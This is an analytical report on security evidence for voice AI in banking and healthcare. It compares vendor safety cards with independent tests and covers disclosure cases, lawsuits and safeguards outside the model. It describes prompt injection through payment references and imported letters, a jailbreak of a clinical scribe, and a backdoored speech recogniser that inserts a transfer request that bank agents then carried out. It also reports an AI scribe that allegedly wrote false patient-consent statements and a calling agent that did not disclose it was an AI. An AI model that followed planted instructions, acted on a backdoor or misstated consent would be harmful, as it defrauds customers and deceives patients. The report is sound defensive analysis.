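Independent results for OpenAI's voice models look much worse than those in OpenAI's system card. The automated tester built by He, Huang and colleagues reached 75.4% of its harmful goals with GPT-Audio, while the card gives GPT-Live-1 a score of 0.97 on illicit behaviour. The models differ, but the type of test probably matters as much. OpenAI used recordings, and although some include users who kept pushing, those users were presumably responding to an older model's answers. The automated tester changed its approach after every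 failure, which is closer to what a fraudster on the phone would do.

OpenAI discloses some unfavorable safety results. In October 2026 it replaced GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT with GPT-Live-1.1. The new version and its smaller counterpart did worse than their predecessors on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report. OpenAI said it would look into the causes but released the models anyway, so a bank or clinic should not assume that a newer version is safer in every respect.

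### The same model on a clinic's phone line

A system card describes a model in a particular setting. In July, OpenAI judged the cybersecurity risk of GPT-Live to be limited because the voice models could not run code, had no broad access to tools of their own, and could only hand work to other OpenAI models. OpenAI promised to reassess the risk before adding tools.

In September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) advertises phone support and the option to choose which model does the reasoning and issues the tool calls, including one from another company. The voice model itself may be as constrained as before, but the bank's or clinic's product as a whole is not. OpenAI's July scores cover GPT-Live working with the models it used in ChatGPT, not a clinic's setup that connects it to a different model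 and an appointment system.

A buyer can look for separate evidence on the second model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers one of the models developers can choose, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. But testing the two models separately can miss failures that arise when one passes information to the other. If a caller says "I've already been verified" and GPT-Live passes this on as "the caller has been verified", the second model may act on a stranger's claim as if it had been checked. Even a model with a perfect score on prompt injection could make this mistake, because nothing it received looked like an attack.

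### Google's cards for voice models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a March model card, is mostly about capability. The model scored 90.8% on a test of multi-step tool calls for booking travel, up from 71.5% for its predecessor. It scored 95.9% on a test of reasoning about speech, compared with 86.6% for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic. Outside companies ran two of the three tests, which makes those results more credible than a vendor's own.

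The headline scores come from the setting that lets the model think longest. With minimal thinking, its score on the speech reasoning test fell from 95.9% to 70.5%. A phone agent has to answer quickly, so a bank might well choose a faster setting, but Google gives no tool-call score for one.

Google describes its safety methods in general terms. It ran automated tests, had specialist teams evaluate the model, did red teaming and held a review before release. It lists six kinds of content that its rules forbid, including medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but doesn't say how often the model produced any of them. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general-purpose model that the voice model is based on. According to Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, that card was last updated on 18 November 2025, four months before the voice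 model's card came out, so it can't contain test results for the finished voice model.

In independent tests of 11 models by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro followed a disguised second voice most often. The voice model based on it may behave differently, but Google's card gives no reason to think so.

Google also argues that the voice model is unlikely to reach the company's thresholds for severe danger because a more capable Gemini model did not reach them. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities such as designing a weapon, which a weaker model is unlikely to do better. But it doesn't apply to resistance to manipulation, because weaker models can be easier to manipulate, as the small model Qwen3-8B was in the SEA tests.

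A later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), covers transcription and translation, which matter more to scribes. Google warns that the transcription models may hallucinate. It also says that the translation model can have trouble with non-native accents and quick switches between languages, and may get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. These warnings are useful to anyone planning to use the translation model in interpreted consultations. The card gives no rates for these problems, so a hospital would have to run its own test to find out how often the transcription models invent text.

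Google has since released Gemini 3.8 Live and a version called Extended Thinking, which it presents as its most advanced models for live dialogue (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). Extended Thinking completed 68.6% of tasks on a general test of voice agents but only 35.1% on the test's banking version, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026). OpenAI describes what appears to be the same banking test as 97 spoken tasks that require looking things up and using account tools. A score of 35.1% would then mean 34 tasks completed and 63 failed. Most of those failures would probably inconvenience customers rather than enable fraud. Even so, this figure from a marketing announcement is more concerning than anything in the vendors' safety sections.

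### Customer stories and clinical products

OpenAI's September announcement includes customer stories. The language-teaching company Speak reports almost 80% fewer interruptions, and Yelp reports that its phone agent handles calls better. Tony Stoyanov, technology chief of a company whose agent talks to patients, says switching to GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code and simplified the code base by 80%.

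None of these customers mentions security. Less code usually means fewer places for flaws, so Stoyanov's change may have made his product safer, but that depends on what the deleted code did. His company had used a cascaded pipeline, where software can check the transcript before the language model answers. If some of the 23,000 deleted lines did that, the company would need to put the check somewhere else. This is possible because GPT-Live-1 still supplies transcripts, but Stoyanov doesn't say whether his company did it.

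For Ontario's approval process, scribe vendors tested the quality of notes, with no attacker involved. Doctronic disclosed more in its response to Mindgard, listing the limits that its Utah system enforces, such as which drugs it can renew. This is useful because it describes what the software will do if someone manipulates the model. Test figures would strengthen the disclosure, such as how many forbidden renewals testers attempted and how many went through.

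### What certificates cover

HiddenLayer correctly complained that a scribe could hold well-known security certifications and still be open to prompt injection, though the complaint needs some qualification.

SOC 2 is an audit report by an accounting firm, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own controls, and the auditor judges them against the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The full report lists any exceptions that the auditor found, but companies usually show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A hospital can't tell from a SOC 2 logo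 on a website which product the auditor examined or what exceptions the auditor found.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses its risks and picks controls for them. An outside body then audits the result. The current edition lists 93 reference controls, including secure coding and security testing of new software.

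HIPAA, a US law on health information, requires health care providers and their suppliers to analyse the risks to patient data, control access and keep audit records. The government doesn't certify compliance, so "HIPAA compliant" on a vendor's website is the vendor's own claim, sometimes backed by a consultant.

None of the three prescribes a test for voice clones, adversarial audio or prompt injection. But all of them require a company to consider its risks, and a good auditor could ask why a scribe that reads letters from strangers has no protection against planted instructions. They also cover ordinary weaknesses, which, according to HiddenLayer, exposed the passwords. If its account is accurate, the certificates gave false assurance about conventional security as well as AI.

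ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and the reference controls include testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards. A certified company therefore can't leave AI out of its risk assessment, but the standard doesn't list attacks to run or set a maximum success rate for them. If a company's policy is to test every release for prompt injection, an auditor might pick 25 releases, find 25 test records and be satisfied, even if every test used the same five prompts, which the model learned to refuse long ago.

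Vendors could reasonably reply that a standard naming particular attacks would soon be out of date, and that companies hire penetration testers, who try to break into a system with permission, to test for such attacks. A penetration test can show whether a system resists them, but only if the testers attacked the model and the software connected to it. A test limited to the website and login page would miss the attacks specific to AI.

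### Firms that sell defences

Security firms such as HiddenLayer, Mindgard and Reality Defender have the opposite incentive to vendors, because they sell more when other companies' products seem dangerous. That doesn't make their findings wrong. Varonis also sells security, but it named the product, described the permission an attacker would need and waited for Google to fix the flaw. Outsiders can check most of that, unlike HiddenLayer's account of an unnamed vendor.

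Claims about trends deserve more suspicion than claims about a single flaw. Suppose a firm monitors 10 million calls in a year, of which 1,000 use cloned voices, and its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It flags 900 clones and 99,990 genuine calls. The next year it signs up more banks and monitors 30 million calls, of which 3,000 use clones. The number of flagged calls rises from about 101,000 to about 303,000. The firm could announce that suspected deepfake calls had tripled, even though the share of calls using clones hasn't changed and over 99% of the flagged calls are genuine in both years. To interpret such a report, a reader needs the number of calls monitored, the false alarm rate, and the number of flagged calls that were later confirmed as fraud.

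Academic researchers have incentives too. Successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, and broad claims attract more readers than narrow ones. The Hong Kong study's abstract, for example, overstated what the researchers had tested. Some researchers also work for companies with something to sell, including Veris AI, which has a platform for testing agents, Composo, which has an evaluation business, and Microsoft, which studied detectors.

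### Research and vendor measurements side by side

| Source | What it covers | Setting | What the numbers measure | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AudioHijack | Models | Laboratory | Attack success | Largely, since most of the models are open |
| Li and colleagues, Aegis | Model with connected software | Simulated companies | Attack success | Partly, since two of the seven models are open |
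| Delgado and colleagues | Spoofing detectors | Role-played phone calls | Clones caught | No, the recordings are private |
| Fox and colleagues | Whole scribes | Simulated consultations | Errors in notes, with no attacker | Partly, the instructions and findings are public |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live | Voice model with the models it hands work to | Users' recordings and synthetic speech | Acceptable responses | No |
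| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Voice model | Standard tests | Accuracy | Partly, outside firms ran two tests |
| HSBC UK, Voice ID | Whole product | Live | Fraud prevented | No |
| HiddenLayer | Whole product | Product in use | Weaknesses found, with no success rate | No, the vendor is unnamed |

Outsiders can't check the figures from live systems, and the studies they can repeat don't involve such systems. This is partly unavoidable, because a bank can't let strangers attack real accounts and has good reason not to publish details of its fraud controls.

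The effect on the numbers can be large. For a hidden instruction to cause a payment, it has to reach the model, the model has to request the payment, and the bank's software has to allow it. The chance of success is

P(payment) = P(reaches the model) × P(model requests it, if reached) × P(software allows it, if requested)

Researchers mostly measure the second factor, which is how often the model follows the attacker's instructions. In a hypothetical case, 20% of instructions survive the phone line, the model follows 60% of those, and the software allows 5% of the resulting requests. The attack then succeeds 0.6% of the time, so a reported rate of 60% overstates the attack's success rate a hundredfold. If the software allows every request, the attack succeeds 12% of the time.

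A vendor that tests only with cooperative customers learns little about any of the three factors. A bank can learn more, because it can record every request that its own software refuses and compare that total with the number it allows. Among these disclosures, HSBC UK's £249 million comes closest to such a figure, but it counts only fraud that the bank noticed. The researchers' figures also omit frauds that succeeded without anyone noticing.

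## How are security problems in deployed systems discovered?

Academics, security firms, reporters and, in Meta's case, criminals found many of the problems described so far. Vendors and their customers probably find more, since they can test every day and read their own logs, but they rarely publish the results. Published cases are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

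Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes the details after a fix or a set deadline. The delay gives the vendor time to protect customers before attackers learn the details, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to act on the report.

### Academics and security firms

Academic researchers mostly attack models rather than finished products. Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about AudioHijack before publishing it, and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Academics can explain why an attack works and measure it on thousands of inputs, but they usually can't test the controls a bank has built around the model. The vendor may also have no faulty code to replace, because the weakness lies in what the model learned.

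Security firms are more likely to test a named product. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* reports that a user could override the limits on Heidi, the scribe used in New Zealand's emergency departments, even after it had passed official review. Health NZ's *Generative AI and large language models* lists Heidi's enterprise version as endorsed following privacy, security and expert-group reviews. Mindgard says the approval process took eight to ten months and that its own testers found the problem on the day they started. It argues that reviews should include attacks on the product as well as checks of documents and intended use. The argument is convincing, although Mindgard sells this kind of testing.

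When Mindgard tried to disclose the attack to Heidi on 19 February 2026, Heidi replied that it did not engage with unsolicited reports. Mindgard said it would publish anyway, and Heidi's security team asked for the details the same day. Mindgard sent them on 23 February. Heidi answered that its new guardrails already blocked the attack, and it let Mindgard check this on a test system. By 1 March Mindgard had confirmed that the reported attack no longer worked, and it published on 18 March, 27 days after first contacting Heidi. Such a retest covers only the reported attack, and a reworded version might still succeed.

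Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, told Green that the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted it. He said nothing could have happened to users, because someone would have had to manipulate their own session and then act on the result. He considers this "a known property of large language models" rather than a flaw in Heidi's product. Health New Zealand called it a minor issue confined to one test session.

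Heidi's argument about harm is stronger, since both sides agree that the test exposed no patient data. The dates also fit Heidi's account of the timing. The attack worked on 3 February and failed by 23 February, so Heidi could have fixed the problem in between without help. But Heidi had not announced the fix, and the public would probably never have heard of the problem without Mindgard's article. The article shows signs of haste. Its ethics statement mentions fake regulatory bulletins, which were part of Mindgard's work on Doctronic but not of the Heidi test.

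### Bug bounties and rules for testers

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Heidi Health (2026) has a disclosure policy but no bounty, though it may occasionally choose to pay. The policy is dated March 2026, the month after Mindgard's report. Heidi promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules, aims to assess reports within five business days, and asks researchers to keep flaws private for up to 90 days while it works on a fix.

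Bug bounties and similar programmes can uncover many kinds of flaws because many people take part, but the company usually decides what the public learns. Heidi Health's *Security Researcher Acknowledgments* (2026), for example, thanked 11 people by name in July but didn't list what they had found, so a hospital can't tell whether they had reported a trivial website setting or a way into patient records.

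The company also decides what testers may try. Heidi lets researchers test for prompt injection by hand in their own accounts. It forbids using automated or high-volume prompting to map the model's behaviour, testing other companies' connected products, and trying to use the model's output to get into Heidi's internal systems. These rules protect patients and keep the service running, but they also limit what testers can learn. Without sending hundreds of prompts, a tester can't measure how often an attack works. And a tester who got the scribe to produce malicious output would have to stop before learning whether the next program accepted it, which was the most damaging step in the chain HiddenLayer described.

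Heidi's rules also conflict. The policy excludes tests on the live product without written permission, but the accompanying guidelines allow researchers to run manual tests there in their own accounts without asking. Heidi invites researchers to email if anything is unclear, and a careful researcher would have to do so.

### VU#649739: a report that nobody answered

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, passes reports of flaws to vendors and publishes them, but sometimes the vendor does not respond. In 2025 Keegan Parr reported that Retell AI, which sells tools for building phone agents, had guardrails too weak to prevent automated scam calls.

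*Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025) describes the problem with Retell's voice agents in CERT/CC's note VU#649739. Retell's customers write instructions for an agent, which then calls people in a human-sounding voice using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 models. According to Kriplani, an attacker with little technical knowledge could use some publicly available information and a few instructions to have the service make large numbers of fake calls. The people who answered might reveal personal data or agree to something harmful.

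CERT/CC notified Retell on 29 August 2025. It then notified four other companies that sell voice agents or tools for building them: Bland AI, Lindy and Vapi AI on 23 September, and Synthflow AI on 24 September. It published the note on 24 November, 87 days after notifying Retell. None of the five companies had sent a statement by then.

The companies' silence doesn't show that the report was right or that they did nothing about it. CERT/CC lists the status of all five as "unknown", and Kriplani's description covers only Retell, so the note is not evidence that the other four have the same problem. The note also contains no test results, so a reader can't tell how many scam scripts Parr tried, how many the service accepted, or whether any criminal had used the service this way.

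Kriplani has no fix to offer, so she advises people not to give sensitive information to AI voice agents, which is hard when the agent sounds human. She also advises developers to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for risky or high-volume tasks. Scammers who build agents will ignore this advice, so it matters most to Retell.

### Is a product that can be misused "vulnerable"?

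A vulnerability usually means a weakness that lets someone access data, change it, or disrupt a system without the owner's permission. The Pipecat flaw fits this definition because a stranger could hang up calls through an operator's phone account. The Retell case involves no break-in because the scammer is a customer and the service does what the customer asks, and the victim is whoever answers the phone.

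On this view, Retell has an abuse problem, much like a phone company whose lines carry scam calls. The remedy is to check who the customers are, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. CERT/CC's machine-readable version of Kriplani's note gives this view some support, because it contains no severity score and no CVE identifier, the number the security industry uses to track a flaw.

The opposing view is that guardrails are a security control, because people outside the company depend on them. If someone can get a service to run a scam it is supposed to refuse, the control has failed, no matter who is harmed. CERT/CC had already taken this approach in April 2025, when its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* treated ways around several companies' safety rules as a vulnerability. A practical argument is that security researchers have an established system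 for contacting vendors, setting deadlines and warning the public, but nothing as well organised for misuse.

Heidi has sent conflicting signals about whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. Welsh told reporters that Mindgard's jailbreak was not a vulnerability in the product. In its policy, Heidi invites reports of prompt injection and jailbreaks and says it treats AI vulnerabilities as "first-class security issues".

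The word "vulnerability" fits best where somebody gets around a limit that a vendor has set, as happened with the jailbreaks of April 2025 and with Heidi. It fits Retell less well, because Kriplani describes guardrails that are too weak but no way of getting past a particular one. The note's title adds to the confusion, because "excessive agency" normally means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, which is mainly a danger to the business that runs it and to its users. The note does not address whether callers could manipulate a bank's agent, which a bank considering Retell would want to know.

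The label has practical consequences. Three days after CERT/CC published, Sonatype (2025), which runs a commercial database of software flaws, listed the problem as a medium-severity flaw (6.9 out of 10) in Retell's Python library. A bank that used the library to answer its own customers' calls could then get a security alert, but replacing the library would not stop a scammer with a separate Retell account.

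### Chance observation and reporters' tests

People discover some problems when they notice something odd. HiddenLayer's investigation started when a researcher saw an AI scribe at a medical appointment. A radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had phoned her about property, was an AI agent, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). She said it did not at first tell her that it was an AI or that it was recording the call.

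A hospital in Ontario learned of a breach in a similar way, when the transcription tool Otter.ai emailed meeting participants a summary and a link to the transcript (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025). In September 2024 the tool, which the hospital had not approved, joined an online meeting of liver specialists and recorded them discussing seven patients. A physician who had left in June 2023 still had the meeting in his personal calendar and had just installed Otter.ai on his own device. The hospital might never have known about the breach if the tool had emailed only him.

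People who notice security problems by chance see how a system behaves in actual use. They miss problems that produce no sound or message, such as a copied database or an AI scribe with too much access to records.

Reporters can test a working service from end to end, including its staff and fallback checks, as Cox did when he used a clone of his voice to get into his own Lloyds account. Using their own accounts avoids the need for a victim. But reporters make few attempts, and failed ones may go unreported because it is not very newsworthy that a bank's security worked.

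### Testing and monitoring by vendors and customers

Vendors can see source code, logs and failed attacks that outsiders can't, and those that invest in looking can find most of the flaws themselves. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in a July 2026 update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). No comparable figure seems to exist for a voice agent or a scribe.

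Customers can test an agent with simulated calls before putting it on the phone line, but the results depend on what they count. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents completed the task on 73.4% of calls in the adversarial group and 52.2% in the group of complex requests. The adversarial average did not show the agents' poor record on confidentiality, so a bank that looked only at the averages might conclude that manipulation was the smaller problem. In four of the 100 scenarios, every agent failed every call, which a bank would notice only by reading the results for each scenario.

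After launch, operators can monitor real calls. Hamming, which sells testing for voice agents, says in its *Voice Agent Log Retention Compliance Checklist* that it has analysed more than four million calls across over 10,000 agents. Only monitoring could produce an incident rate, because the operator knows the total number of calls. But the operator still has to recognise attacks, and a fraudster who gives a customer's correct security answers produces much the same transcript as the customer would.

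### Regulators and incident databases

A regulator can get answers that a company would not give a reporter. The Ontario hospital had to explain to the privacy commissioner how the recording happened and what it had done since. The hospital had told 65 recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left the hospital. It had also asked the former physician to get Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he never replied. The commissioner's office told the hospital to ask Otter.ai itself, and to make the host approve everyone who joins a meeting about patients.

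The hospital told the commissioner's office about the breach 85 days after the meeting, and the office's letter came ten months later. Regulators who rely on such reports miss any problem that the organisation has not noticed or does not think it has to report.

The letter is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. It appears there under a broader entry about transcription services that leaked workplace discussions. Because one entry can cover several failures, the number of entries isn't a count of failures. An incident that nobody writes about publicly is also unlikely to appear.

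Health care has older systems for reporting harm, such as the UK's Yellow Card scheme and MAUDE, the US regulator's database of medical device problems. They can record software failures, but they are built around medicines and medical devices, and many scribes are sold as office tools. Mindgard cites legal guidance that Australia's regulator generally exempts scribes because they only produce documents, but that a scribe could lose the exemption if it supports diagnosis. Green mentions Australian media reports that the regulator was reviewing Heidi.

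Even with a clear duty to report, problems with an AI scribe would go unreported unless someone suspected the software. If a wrong dose in a note harmed a patient, the hospital might record a medication error without mentioning the software that wrote the note. A clinician who corrects the draft in time may report nothing, although such near misses would be the best early warning.

Banks in the United States report suspected fraud through a separate system run by FinCEN, a part of the Treasury. In 2024, FinCEN asked them to mark cases involving deepfakes with a set term. These reports could help the government follow the trend, but the law keeps them confidential, so researchers and other banks' customers can't use them to find out which voice checks failed.

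### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo says he learned from his own medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had recorded his July 2025 appointment. Sharp had started using Abridge's AI scribe that April. Saucedo filed a proposed class action in late November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

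de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports Saucedo's claim that Abridge's notes automatically included statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this had not happened. If he is right, a hospital that audited consent by reading its charts would have found no gaps, because the product under audit had written the consent statements. A red team might also have missed the problem, because the scribe produced the false statements without an attacker.

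In the complaint, Saucedo also alleges that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. He says that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on the servers for about a month. He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, but he is one side of a lawsuit, and the estimate doesn't show how many of them had agreed. Sharp told de Marco that it could not comment on the case.

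In April 2026 Christina Washington and two other patients brought a similar case against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. According to TechTarget, they say they received no clear notice that an AI system would record their appointments and send the conversations elsewhere for processing. They rely on two Californian privacy laws and the federal wiretapping law. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they make their allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things plaintiffs believe but may not know first-hand.

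Lawsuits can reveal evidence that outside testers would not see, because a court can order a company to hand over contracts, settings and internal messages. But they are slow, and many settle before the evidence becomes public. They also require a plaintiff who has noticed something, as Saucedo did by reading his notes, so a patient whose data leaked without a trace would have no evidence to take to a lawyer.

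### Criminal use

Criminals test a deployed system most realistically, because they face all of a company's defences and keep only the methods that make money. Companies can discover these attacks late. Meta, for example, took about six weeks to notice that attackers were using its support tool.

Victims of a voice-based attack may never learn exactly how it worked. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) reports that voice-based hacking campaigns struck some of the largest US money managers, including hedge funds and banks. A firm can learn from its logs which password a caller obtained, but it may be unable to check whether the voice was synthetic unless it recorded the call.

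### Why published cases give no rate

Suppose that N systems are in use and a share v of them has a serious flaw. If t is the chance that someone finds the flaw and p the chance that the finder publishes it, then

expected published cases = N × v × t × p

The same number of published cases can result from very different rates of serious flaws. Ten published cases among 1,000 AI scribes could mean that 2% of the scribes have a serious flaw, and that testers find half of these flaws and publish them all (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 10). They could also mean that 50% have a serious flaw, and that testers find a tenth of these flaws and publish a fifth of the ones they find (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10). Serious flaws are 25 times as common in the second scenario.

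The value of t is hard to estimate because testers choose their targets. A security firm gets more attention for testing a scribe used across a national health service than one used in three clinics, and researchers look first at systems where they suspect a weakness. Contracts and testing rules also reduce t by an unknown amount. A hospital that rents a scribe may need the vendor's permission to run test attacks on it, and may have agreed to keep the results private.

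Whether an attack becomes public depends partly on its victims. A bank that loses money to a cloned voice has little to gain from disclosing the attack and showing other criminals that the method works, and a customer who was deceived by one may be embarrassed to report it. Even the Ontario commissioner's published letter does not name the hospital.

Some attacks also leave logs that look normal. Researchers at Imperial College London tampered with Whisper, the speech recogniser, so that it transcribed other people normally but added a request for a $5,000 transfer when it heard the actor Judi Dench. It added the request more than nine times in ten, according to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026). When the researchers passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, those running on Claude Haiku made the transfer about half the time, and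 those running on Claude Opus about four times in five.

At a real bank, the transcript would show a customer asking for a transfer, and the log would show an agent making it. An investigator would have to compare the transcript with the recording to discover that she had never asked for it. The best evidence would be lost if the bank deleted the recording after a month, as Sharp reportedly said its vendor might, and the customer did not question the payment until the sixth week.

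This attack is hard to carry out because the attacker needs access to the model during training. Retraining Whisper on ordinary speech also nearly removed the tampering. Logs can miss simpler attacks too, as the Dialogflow flaw showed.

### What AI-driven bug finding changes

AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, had expected about 66,000 for the year. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI. Part of the surge comes from two organisations that catalogue flaws and have also been adding old ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs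 toward 66,000* (2026).

The number of known flaws has doubled, but this does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. VulnCheck says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, and a steady share of the doubled total would be about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. However, the US government's catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws as of July, according to Business Standard. The two lists may use different criteria, and the July figure is older. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams consider known exploitation, their own exposure and the effect on the business when deciding what to fix first. For example, the Pipecat flaw was scored "high" but posed little risk to a bank that had never exposed the testing program.

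Security flaws are also being found faster than people can deal with them. Someone has to confirm each report, contact the vendor, write the fix and install it. Attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours a year earlier, according to an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future quoted by Business Standard. A vendor's quick fix would do little to protect a clinic that updates its software once a month.

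For voice AI, the tools are likely to help most with the ordinary software around the model, such as the service that turned notes into PDFs in HiddenLayer's account. CVE counts will omit many flaws in this software. A flaw in a service that runs only on the vendor's computers may never get a CVE entry, because customers have nothing to install. Public databases can also omit flaws in AI-written programs that a company makes for its own use.

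AI agents can also test a voice system by talking to it. The security company Codewall says that its agent found four flaws in Jack & Jill, a recruiting service with two voice agents, and combined them within an hour to take control of company accounts. The agent then used generated speech to try persuasion and jailbreaks on one of the voice agents over 28 rounds. The guardrails held, although the voice agent accepted the claim that it was talking to Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*. The account comes entirely from Codewall, but it is plausible that the attacker gained far more from ordinary software flaws than from conversation.

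Vendors can test their own products with AI agents whenever they like, but outsiders often need permission. Heidi requires written approval for any automated scanning, and a researcher who used an AI agent without that approval would lose the company's promise not to sue.

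## Which safeguards limit the damage, and who must provide them?

Someone will probably fool the model eventually, so other software has to restrict what the model may do. For a payment, the most useful safeguards are a permission check in the bank's systems and a confirmation, sent outside the call, that shows the customer the payee and amount. For a prescription, the most useful are limited access to records and a required clinician's signature that the AI scribe cannot supply. When these safeguards fail, the bank or clinic is usually held responsible first, even if a vendor built the system.

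### Anna's transfer with controls outside the model

Suppose Anna asks to send £400 to her landlord, but an instruction hidden in the reference line of an old payment makes the model request a £4,000 payment to a stranger instead.

The bank's software should treat that tool call as a request from an untrusted program. It takes Anna's identity from the session token it issued after the identity check and ignores anything the model writes about who is calling. It then checks that the account is hers, that she has paid this payee before, and that the amount is within her limit. Anna has never paid the stranger's account, so the software holds the payment.

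Fixed rules work best when programmers can define them exactly. Query-only access stopped every authentication bypass in Aegis, but fixed rules helped much less in TACT-Bench, where some violations were visible only in the conversation.

The bank then asks Anna to confirm through a second channel, such as its app. The app shows the payee and amount that the banking software received, not the model's description of them, so Anna sees £4,000 and a name she doesn't know. This also lets her catch accidental errors, such as "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty".

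An "approve" button alone is a weak confirmation because attackers can send request after request until the user taps yes to make them stop. For this reason, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's digital identity standard, does not allow it for logins. The user must instead copy a code from one channel to the other, for example by typing into the app a number that the voice agent has just read out. The code must have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes.

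NIST also caps consecutive failed attempts on an account at 100. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance would be 1 in 100 against a four-digit PIN, so a bank that relies on PINs needs a much lower cap. The bank's software must count the failed attempts, because the model may not have access to earlier calls.

Fraudsters can also try to have the confirmation sent to themselves. NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of authentication, which needs its own checks. Similar checks on new email addresses would have stopped the Instagram hijackings, in which attackers gave Meta's support tool their own email addresses.

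Spending limits cap the loss whatever the cause. If the agent can send new payees at most £500 a day and Anna notices the problem after three days, she loses no more than £1,500. An attacker with many accounts can stay under every individual limit, so the bank also has to monitor totals across customers. The attackers who targeted Meta averaged up to about 460 accounts a day, so a limit on the total number of resets sent to new addresses might have raised an alarm within the first week.

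Finally, a person should approve any action the bank can't undo. Staff can unfreeze a card in a minute, but they may never recover an instant transfer. For a large payment to a new payee, an employee could call Anna on the number on file. The employee needs to check the request in the banking software rather than rely on the model's summary, which could be misleading if the model has been hijacked.

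### One prescription change

In the example of the man with chest pain, his physician tells him to restart his blood thinner, apixaban, at 5 mg twice a day. A planted instruction in an imported letter makes the scribe draft an order for 10 mg.

The scribe's account should be able to read only the current patient's record, only during the visit, and create only unsigned drafts. The instruction then can't make the scribe fetch other patients' records or send the order to a pharmacy. The prescribing software checks the draft against the patient's allergies, the patient's other medicines and the drug's usual doses. It would stop 50 mg but might accept 10 mg, because doctors use that dose for the first week of treating a blood clot.

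The physician is the remaining safeguard. The screen should show the new order beside the old one, with the part of the transcript that produced the new order, and the physician should sign with credentials the scribe cannot use. US rules already let an assistant prepare an electronic prescription for a controlled drug but allow only the prescriber to sign it, using two forms of authentication. Texting the drug and dose to the patient adds a check through a second channel, because the patient may remember the physician saying a different dose.

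Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because physicians often miss errors in drafts. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people rely more on a computer's suggestion when they have to act urgently. An emergency department is therefore a poor place to rely on approval alone.

The hospital's vendor can also isolate its services. A program that turns notes into PDFs needs neither passwords nor access to the internal network. If HiddenLayer's vendor had run this program separately, with access only to the note it was converting, the attack would probably have produced only one bad document. The same reasoning applies to Dialogflow CX, where agents shared an environment.

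### Keeping recordings and keeping evidence

Deleting recordings quickly limits what a thief can take. In HiddenLayer's case, deleting them after one day would have cut the number of exposed consultations from perhaps four million to about 290,000, which is still a huge breach.

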